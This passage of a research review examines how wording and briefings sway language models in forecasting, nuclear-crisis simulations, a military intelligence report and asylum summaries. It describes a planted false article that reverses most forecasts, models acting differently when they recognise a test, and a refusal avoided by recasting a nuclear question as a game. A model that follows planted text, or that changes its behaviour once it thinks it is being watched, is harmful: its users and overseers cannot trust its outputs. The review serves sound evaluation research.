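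Abstaining whenever information is missing would be a poor rule for situation reports, because every report leaves something out and a general who asks about a crossing needs an estimate. If the missing information could change the answer, a model can give one estimate for each possibility. For the report that lists only three alarming signs, it could put the chance of a crossing at 75 percent if the analysts checked only those three, and at 10 percent if they checked all six and listed every sign they found. The response could also include a question about which was the case.

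## Forecasts checked against what happened

Experiments on wording and summaries can show that two versions of a report lead to different answers, but usually not which answer is better. With forecasts, researchers can score each answer once the outcome is known, without relying on another model's judgment of the full text.

The most common measure is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

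$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(o_i-p_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In the border example, a reader who assumed that the three alarming signs were all the analysts had found would say 75 percent, while one who knew that the report listed every sign present would say 10 percent. If the army stays put, the first reader scores 0.75² = 0.5625 and the second 0.1² = 0.01. If it crosses, the first scores 0.0625 and the second 0.81, so a single crossing would make the worse reasoner look better. Over many such periods, with a crossing in one out of ten, the first reader would average 0.51 and the second 0.09.

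A score below 0.25 is not necessarily good. If 15 percent of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who reads nothing and always says 15 percent will score about 0.13.

### Systems that write their own briefings

A forecasting system usually starts with only a question and must write its own briefing. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical design from earlier work by Halawi and colleagues. A model writes search queries, retrieves articles published before the forecast date, rates their relevance, and summarizes the highest-rated ones. It then estimates the probability several times from the summary, and the system takes the median.

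Larger systems run many searches in parallel. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt two of them from published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search and forecast separately. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among them, runs up to three more searches, and replaces the average forecast with its own only if it is highly confident. The other system, from xAI, which makes the Grok models, averages eight independent forecasts.

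Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't correct an error that all the agents share, for instance because they all found the same misleading article.

### How the systems compare with people

The best systems are now about level with expert human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and it is down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. On yes-or-no questions, a 20-point gap means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point gap means about 0.3 percent lower. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

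ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The systems did best relative to superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as share prices. On questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events, only one named system ranked above the superforecasters.

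Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the models are being compared with a human record that has not been updated since. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

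### Leaks, copied prices and small samples

Testing a model on past questions is quick, but the articles it reads may reveal the outcome. Their stated dates are too unreliable to prevent this. In Lu and Zhang's collection of 17.4 million news articles, the stated dates ran from 1995 to 2029. Lu and Zhang relied instead on the time when software had collected each article, and found that none of 10,000 retrieved articles violated their cutoff.

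The model may also remember the outcome from its training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues on this problem. If an event happened before the training data ended, a correct answer could come from memory or from forecasting, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. Zhang and Stadie asked their models about 20 events from 2026 without letting them search, and every model answered "unknown" each time. It is safer to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench does. Epoch AI says this removes the risk of training-data contamination, though researchers then have to wait for the outcomes.

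Even live questions can give misleading scores. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A program that copied the price would outrank most of these forecasters without reading any news, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a system reads reports well.

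Small samples are a problem because scores vary so much between questions. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from one question to the next. For an average difference of 0.02 to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, they would need about this many questions:

$$\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.2}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 384$$

In a well-known 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues found that a group of twelve models rivalled a human crowd at forecasting, but the study used only 31 questions.

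### Forecasting events with and without news

News made the small models in Lu and Zhang's experiment less accurate. The experiment used 500 questions from forecasting platforms, and 15 percent of the events happened.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 49% | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with fewer articles and a cautious prompt | 39% | 0.184 |
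| Hermes 3 8B, no news | 42% | 0.192 |
| Hermes 3 8B, with news | 48% | 0.226 |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 |
| Market prices | | 0.074 |

When given news, both models became slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but their scores got worse because the news raised their forecasts too much overall. The increase may be a selection effect, since journalists write about things that might happen and seldom report that nothing has changed. A model that treats each article as new evidence that the event is coming will overestimate its probability, as will a reader who sees only the alarming signs at the border.

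How the system presented the articles also mattered. The score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 when Qwen made a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and the system took the median. Lu and Zhang think this works because the model no longer sees many articles together. Including a forecast without news may also have helped.

The best systems all search the news and do about as well as experts, so this problem probably affects them less. Still, *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news sometimes improved forecasts and sometimes made them worse, partly because the models anchored on rumours and gave recent events too much weight. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), giving small reasoning models the whole sequence of news updates brought no consistent benefit over giving them only the latest one. That experiment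 compared the models' revisions with those of human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether the extra news made the forecasts less accurate.

### A single misleading article

Zhang and Stadie tested how far one false article could change a forecast. When they put it directly into the model's material, it reversed 74 to 82 percent of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. They also added it to a news archive and let each system search as usual. These are the results for questions about politics:

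| System | Reversals with the article supplied | Searches that found the article | Reversals after the system's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | 77% | 97% | 74% |

The two larger systems were less easily swayed than the smaller ones when they were given the article directly. But they search so widely that they almost always found it on their own, so in practice it changed their forecasts about twice as often as it changed the smaller systems' forecasts.

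Reversing a forecast after reading a false article can be reasonable, because a reader should normally update on a plausible report of an important event, and the models had no reliable way to check the story. When asked whether a passage was fabricated, they flagged the false articles but also nearly half of the genuine ones. Genuine articles reversed forecasts only a third as often as false ones, but each false article was written to support one answer, so the difference doesn't mean that models prefer false news.

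The models' behavior in other tests is harder to defend. Lu and Zhang found that false articles raised Qwen's forecasts by about 21 percentage points whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. When Zhang and Stadie gave models two false articles that supported opposite conclusions, the models made confident forecasts instead of moving towards 50 percent.

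The false articles barely changed average accuracy, because they sometimes pointed in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one. A forecaster's record can therefore look normal even when a single article determines many of its answers. Researchers can detect this only by varying the report and comparing the answers.

### Asking whether the event will not happen

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 60 percent chance that an army will cross the border within two weeks, and in a separate query gives a 50 percent chance that it won't, the two probabilities add up to 110 percent, so at least one is wrong. This is the forecasting counterpart of the experiments on gain and loss wording.

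The check is especially useful for distant events. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a pair of opposite questions about whether anyone will revive or emulate a cryopreserved person before 2200. Nobody will be able to score the forecasts for a long time, but the two probabilities should already sum to one.

Requiring an exact sum would be too strict, because a model's answers vary at random. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore treat each forecast as a noisy estimate of a true probability and measure the violation relative to the expected noise:

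$$v=\frac{|F(P)+F(\neg P)-1|}{\sqrt{F(P)(1-F(P))+F(\neg P)(1-F(\neg P))+\beta}}$$

*F*(*P*) is the forecast for the event, *F*(¬*P*) is the forecast for its negation, and β is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Ignoring β, answers of 60 and 50 percent give a violation of 0.14, while answers of 11 and 99 percent, which also add up to 110 percent, give 0.30. The same gap produces a larger violation near certainty because random variation should be smaller there. A forecaster fails the check if the violation exceeds a chosen threshold.

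Averaging an inconsistent pair of answers can also improve the forecast. A 50 percent chance of no crossing implies a 50 percent chance of a crossing, and averaging this with the direct answer of 60 percent gives 55 percent. Whatever happens, the Brier score of the average is better than the mean of the two separate scores by a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts. The gain is 0.0025 for a 10-point gap and 0.0225 for a 30-point gap. The latter is slightly more than the difference between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

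Passing the check doesn't make a forecast good, since a model that always answers 50 percent passes perfectly.

### Numerical series: finding the document and losing the figures

Forecasting a numerical series, such as a household's electricity use over the next week, requires different information from forecasting a political event. The forecaster already has the series' past values and uses a report mainly to learn when the pattern will change, by how much, and for how long.

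In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents could write such a report. For 279 forecasting tasks, they spread the useful evidence over several documents and mixed these with misleading ones, for example about the wrong period. Each agent searched the documents and wrote up its findings for a forecasting model to use. The table shows results with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the forecaster. The error measure compares the whole range of predicted values with the actual ones, and lower is better.

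| Source of the report | Useful documents found | Useful evidence reported | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | | | 0.341 |
| Bench2Future | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.649 |
| DrBench | 9.7% | 3.4% | 0.599 |
| OpenDR | 9.7% | 4.3% | 0.566 |
| Codex | 50.6% | 27.9% | 0.336 |
| Original context, supplied directly | | | 0.253 |

Reports from three of the agents made the forecasts much worse than having no report. Codex, an OpenAI agent, found half of the useful documents but reported little more than a quarter of the evidence, and its reports hardly helped this forecaster. On a subset of the tasks, removing the misleading material from Codex's reports closed about half the gap between the forecasts made with them and those made with the correct evidence. The forecaster did worse with the useful documents themselves than with nothing, so it did need them summarized.

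Tang and colleagues examined one failure in detail, a forecast of a cottage's electricity use after a renovation. The documents gave the hours of the work (18:00 to midnight on 12 October), the number of low readings (169), and when the household was fully occupied again (1:00 the next morning). They also described the resulting increase as permanent. Codex evidently used these documents, because its report echoed their phrasing. But the report reduced the hours to a "renovation and heavy-labor phase", left out the count, gave only the date of the return, and described electricity use as "rising". Tang and colleagues call this "specificity collapse" and suggest that the agent tends to write fluent analysis rather than copy exact figures.

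The report scored zero for the four main pieces of evidence, which seems harsh because the forecaster also had the hourly readings and could see when use was low and when it jumped. Replacing "permanent" with "rising" is probably the more serious loss, because a permanent increase implies that use will stay flat at a higher level, whereas rising use implies that it will keep climbing. The forecaster can't tell from past readings which will happen next. This is a single case with synthetic documents, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake with real sources.

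One way to catch such losses is to make a forecast from the summary alone. *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this when building a set of model explanations for forecasts of energy use, sales, traffic and share prices. One model shortens a long explanation, with instructions to keep the important numbers, events and trends and not to be too concise. A second model makes a forecast from the short version. If the forecast is poor, a third model suggests what the summary may have lost, such as a range of "10-15 units", and the first model tries again. The system keeps the summary only if the forecast is accurate.

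This test is stricter than asking whether a summary reads well. It also doesn't assume that the judgment from the full text is correct, as counting decision flips in financial summaries does. But it works as a filter, so it can't show how often an ordinary summary would pass. The explanations also had an unfair advantage, because Ahamed and colleagues let the system look up events from the period it was forecasting.

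Asking a model to reason before forecasting doesn't improve accuracy on every series. It reduced one model's error on solar power from 1.037 to 0.834, but in one example with Amazon's share price the error rose from 0.715 to 1.114. Ahamed and colleagues call this "narrative bias", where the model invents a causal story for movements that are largely random.

A filter based on outcomes can reward such stories too. If a share price happens to rise, a summary that confidently predicted the rise will pass, while one that correctly described the evidence as weak may fail. Testing the same summarizer on many past cases and scoring all its summaries, not just the successful ones, would reduce the role of luck.

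## Simulated crises and military advice

Researchers can score a forecast once they know the outcome, but advice in a crisis is harder to judge. If a leader follows a model's advice to threaten force and the other side backs down, nobody can know what would have happened without the threat. Most studies of military advice therefore use simulations, in which researchers can give a model the same crisis many times and change one part of the briefing.

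Much of this work follows a wargame that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, a single model played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing each nation's moves from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback.

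A long game is a poor test of framing, though, because each run has its own history after the first day. Two runs that began with slightly different briefings soon differ in many other ways. A test with a single question is less realistic, but its results are much easier to interpret.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that models may still shape the assessments and options those humans see.

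Two specialists in international security wrote 151 short scenarios. Seventy-six are about escalation in a crisis or war, and the rest are about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. Filling in different countries and adding certain sentences turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

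In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes.

Each scenario came in three versions. The first described only the situation. The second added one sentence about an existential threat and another about a strategic (high-yield) nuclear strike. In the China scenario, these were "Strategists argue that this may be an existential threat to national interests" and "Some are advocating for using a high yield nuclear strike in response." The third combined the existential threat with a tactical (low-yield) strike instead. The table shows how often each model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

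| Model | No added sentences | Existential threat and strategic strike | Existential threat and tactical strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% | 21.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
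| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 7.5% |

The strategic version significantly raised the rate for DeepSeek, GPT and GLM, and the tactical version did so only for DeepSeek. Neither version significantly changed the rate for Claude or the other four models. Jensen and colleagues may have missed small effects on some of these models because they used a strict threshold to account for making 24 comparisons. For Claude, the plausible effect of the strategic version ranges from almost no change to an increase of 2.3 percentage points.

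Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Claude never recommended nuclear use, and the other models each did so in under 2 percent of their escalation responses.

### Whether the added sentences justify the change

The added sentences contain new claims, so this is not equivalence framing. One is that strategists see a possible threat to the nation's vital interests or survival, and the other is that some people want a nuclear strike. A reader who trusts the strategists has some reason to think the stakes are higher than the bare description suggests, and higher stakes could justify a stronger threat.

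The sentence about a strike is harder to treat as evidence. Nuclear use is already on the list of options, so the sentence adds only that someone favours it, without identifying who or why. In the border example, knowing that some advisers want to attack first would do little to help a reader judge whether the neighbouring army will cross, unless the advisers knew something that the report left out.

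Jensen and colleagues did not test either sentence alone, so they cannot say how much of DeepSeek's 8.3-point rise came from the more defensible one. They designed the sentences to leave the event and the options unchanged, so their experiment resembles those on stated conclusions, in which a model reads someone else's verdict alongside the evidence.

DeepSeek and ERNIE chose nuclear options significantly more often in the strategic version than in the tactical one. They may have been responding to the size of the weapon or to the advice in the report. In the typical wording that Jensen and colleagues give, decision-makers are "advocating" the strategic strike, while the tactical strike is only "a possible option". A version in which the same decision-makers advocate restraint would help to show whether models follow whatever advice the report mentions.

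### Five answers to the same question

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answer options each time, so the runs were not quite identical. But each position on the list received between 17 and 23 percent of a model's answers, close to the 20 percent expected if position made no difference, so most of the disagreement is probably random.

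Random variation on this scale makes it hard to detect framing in any one answer. Suppose a model has a 16 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option on every prompt, and that the added sentences raise this to 24 percent, roughly as they did for DeepSeek. Two readings of the original version would disagree about whether to choose a nuclear option with probability

$$2\times 0.16\times 0.84\approx 0.27$$

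while one reading of each version would disagree with probability

$$0.16\times 0.76+0.84\times 0.24\approx 0.32$$

Only about five points of the 32 percent would come from the added sentences. An official who asked once with each version and got different answers would usually be seeing noise. The effect would still matter to an organization that asks such questions thousands of times.

For 11 percent of prompts, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. Some disagreement between runs is harmless because the model rates the options about equally, but that is a weak defense of differences this large.

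Earlier work found similar instability in written advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise a president during a crisis over Taiwan. They scored the difference between two answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated), and treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed.

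Two answers from GPT-4 to the same prompt scored 0.73. One recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The other recommended spending $200 million on automated defences for the fleet and allowing crews to use flares or sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia.

To test the effect of wording alone, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and turned off random word choice. The advice still varied in substance, but less than when the models answered the same prompt repeatedly at their normal level of randomness. In the detailed results, rewording had about as much effect as a very low level of randomness, and less for GPT-4. The abstract gives a stronger impression, that rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling for most of the models. All these models are now old, and the rewording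 test covered only OpenAI's.

### Which country receives the advice

The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31.1 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 19.9 percent for Pakistan and 9.6 percent for the United States. GLM chose one 55 percent of the time for North Korea and 12.6 percent for the United States. Claude varied less and chose nuclear options most often for Pakistan.

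These differences may be reasonable. When a prompt names a country, the model draws on what it has learned about that country's forces, enemies and doctrine. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues read a small sample of responses and found that a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. They decline to call the differences bias, because that would require a neutral standard.

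Shrivastava and colleagues found that replacing country names with colours usually didn't change how inconsistent the advice was. This is compatible with the benchmark results, because a model could give equally varied advice to two countries while recommending much more force to one of them.

### Deadlines and the leader's profile

A briefing can also change the incentives in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both sides publicly declared an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had declared.

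In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 means using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means full-scale nuclear war. Claude's peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's change to "temporal framing", but a deadline changes the facts of the game. A player losing on the last turn has no time to recover, so taking more risk may be sensible, as it was for the losing team in Payne's earlier sports story. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, including fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. Payne acknowledges this but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was responsible. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether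 the deadline caused the change.

Each model also received a profile, loosely based on the Cold War, of the leader it was playing. Critics might say that these profiles primed the models to imitate history. Payne replies that each model kept its own style when playing either side, and that models given the same profiles behaved very differently.

This shows that the profiles did not determine the results, but they could still have influenced them. The briefing described one leader as unpredictable, and Claude and Gemini sometimes presented unpredictability as a strategic asset, while GPT-5.2 never did. A profile may therefore affect some models more than others, but measuring the difference would require games without profiles.

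### The same crisis in another language

Translation comes closer to equivalence framing. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power on the last move of a game. The country's opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, and a nuclear launch wins the game immediately. The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics.

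When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When its side was winning comfortably, it launched in 40 percent of English runs and no Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when it was winning (13 percent against 53), but in French it always launched, whereas Claude Sonnet never did. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Each combination had 30 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

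Claude's translation of the prompts might have altered their tone, so Touchent also kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, so translation cannot be the whole explanation.

The instruction in that experiment to analyse the problem in English more than doubled the rate at which Claude launched, although Claude would presumably have used English anyway. Without the instruction, it had launched in only 40 percent of runs of the same English scenario. At least in this game, an instruction that looks neutral can evidently change a recommendation far more than the sentences in the benchmark did.

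### Instructions that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter wanted to know whether a user without technical skills could restrain a model. They reran one version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed either the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They ran each variation ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
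|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.4 | |
| About 50 words of background on escalation | 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to plan how to balance objectives and risk | 4.6 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.8 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.0 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.3 | 48% |

Telling the model what to think about had much more effect than telling it facts about escalation. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They argue that their test was a hard one because the model had little safety training.

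Unsurprisingly, a model told to consider de-escalation escalates less. The experiment shows that the model follows the instruction but not that its advice improves. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, and a nation that surrendered on the first day would have a very low escalation score. This responsiveness to instructions is also a weakness, since an instruction to show resolve might raise the score just as easily.

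Such an instruction also might not protect a model from a slanted report. It could lower the share of nuclear choices equally in all versions of the benchmark, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The standard sentence that Zhang and colleagues used for gains and losses instead removed the difference between versions. The equivalent for the benchmark would be to remove the unnamed advocates, or to report the views and reasons of officials on both sides.

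### Comparing models with people

Some researchers judge models against human decisions. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with graduate students in four training exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. For each country or organization, a group of students chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists written by their instructors, and the models chose from the same lists.

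In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. This is hardly better than guessing, which would produce agreement of roughly 17 to 33 percent because each list had three to six actions.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people revise their strategies differently as a crisis develops. A simpler explanation is that the two groups received different information. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the prompt printed in the paper covers both rounds at once. If the researchers used it as printed, the models had to choose their second moves without knowing the results of their first. It would be a fairer test to give the models those results before the second round.

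The students were not experts either, so a model could agree with them and still be wrong. It would help to know how often two groups of students given the same role agree with each other. If they agreed only half the time, the best models' first-round scores would look quite good.

### Objections to the simulations

Real advisers can propose conditions, ask for more information or combine several measures, but a multiple-choice question rules these out. Jensen and colleagues reply that fixed options let them change one thing at a time and compare thousands of answers, and that military planners also give leaders a short list of options.

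They also checked the lists by rerunning a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 28 of 72 responses on other subjects. At least one of two experts matched 28 of these 40 alternatives to the model's usual answer. The lists therefore seem adequate for measuring broad tendencies in escalation, but less so for arms control, where models rejected the options in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

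The scenarios are also invented and very short. Jensen and colleagues based them on published research about real crises, and military officers who reviewed some of them judged all of those valid. But in the China scenario, the two added sentences make up about two-fifths of the text before the answer options. In a ten-page report, they would be easy to overlook unless the writer put them in the summary. The benchmark may therefore overstate the effect of one alarming sentence in a long report, though a real report could contain many such sentences.

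Most of these scenarios have no correct answer. Jensen and colleagues chose not to collect expert answers because experts can disagree starkly, so they would have needed answers from a wide range of people. They measured how the models' answers are distributed and what changes them. These measurements can show that a model is unstable or that its advice depends on the language of the prompt, but not whether DeepSeek was too cautious without the added sentences or too aggressive with them.

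A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test or treats the crisis as a game. Jensen and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Touchent found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game, so Touchent used a game. In one response, GPT-5.2 justified launching partly on the grounds that the game had no penalty for it.

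GPT-5.2's results vary enormously between set-ups. It launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs, whatever the language or scenario. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 0.01 percent of escalation responses. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons whenever there was a deadline, but reached full-scale nuclear war only when the simulation's random accidents escalated its choices. These results don't contradict one another, because the rules and stakes differed, but none of them alone shows how GPT-5.2 would advise a real government.

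Comparisons within one study are safer. If a model treats every version of a scenario as a test, the effect largely cancels out when researchers compare the versions. Some of it remains, because a model that avoids nuclear answers whenever it treats a scenario as a test can change its answers only slightly in response to an alarming sentence. Claude's answers did not change significantly, which could mean that it gives such sentences little weight, or that it is cautious about any question that mentions nuclear weapons. Researchers could check by putting the same event and the same added sentences into a routine staff summary that calls for several ordinary decisions as well as the nuclear one.

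## Reports written or read by models in government

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the claim was false and that the analyst behind it had used AI.

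*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials halted the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence more closely and discovered the chatbot's mistake.

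This account relies on four unnamed people, two of whom described the preparations to board. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The four people may have learned some of the details from the same internal account, in which case they are weaker evidence than four independent witnesses.

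One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". But CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It might have mistaken an industrial pump for a similar part used in enriching uranium, or it might have invented a cargo that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

### The false claim and the standard format

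Readers were likely to trust the chatbot's false claim more in the standard report format than in an email or a chat window. Schuler writes that the format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, which readers would normally expect a trained analyst to have drawn from the evidence. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they went back to that evidence, so the report evidently did not make its origin clear.

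An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the odds that a ship like this one is carrying nuclear components are 1 to 200, and that both a trained analyst and a chatbot would recognize such a cargo 80 percent of the time. The analyst wrongly identifies a harmless cargo as nuclear once in 1,000 times, and the chatbot once in 50. The odds after a report from the analyst (left) and from the chatbot (right) are:

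$$\frac{1}{200}\times\frac{0.8}{0.001}=4\qquad\qquad\frac{1}{200}\times\frac{0.8}{0.02}=0.2$$

That is an 80 percent chance for the analyst's report and 17 percent for the chatbot's. A commander might reasonably prepare a boarding party at 80 percent, but would probably have someone check the manifest first at 17 percent. The commander would have known which figure to use if the report had included the kind of source description specified in the ODNI's directive.

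The incident cannot show how much the format contributed. During a war, officials might have reacted the same way to a plain note that mentioned nuclear components and a chatbot. Researchers could test this by showing officers the same finding as a finished report and as a chatbot's answer, and comparing their recommendations.

It is also weak evidence of how often such errors happen. Reporters are likely to hear about a near-collision with China, but not about a false report that everyone ignored or the accurate reports analysts have written with the same tools. In this case, somebody checked the evidence only after aircraft were in the air.

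### Summaries of asylum interviews

Caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarize these transcripts, and a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarizes official information about conditions in the claimant's country. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, found that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summaries followed in April 2026.

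The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers in the pilots who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 percent. This implies that the review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Quality reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups and did not blame the tool for any of the faulty ones. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had not affected the quality of decisions.

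However, specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary, which is the main risk in ordinary use. The comparison group also logged only 95 cases, and the reviewers looked at a sample of the decisions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The Home Office said a full rollout would need further evaluation.

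### What "failed" meant

Specialists checked 203 summaries in the first four months after the rollout. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. The published figures do not explain the other 19.

The Open Rights Group complained that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a reply to a freedom of information request, quoted by Illingworth, the Home Office said that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a score of 2 or less for "consistency", meaning factual accuracy.

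Relevance, another of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score it, but a low score cannot make a summary fail. A summary that accurately described a claimant's journey but omitted an account of torture could therefore pass, unless the specialist decided that the omission also made it useless for orientation.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April–July 2026 |
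|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at the first review, 15% at the second |

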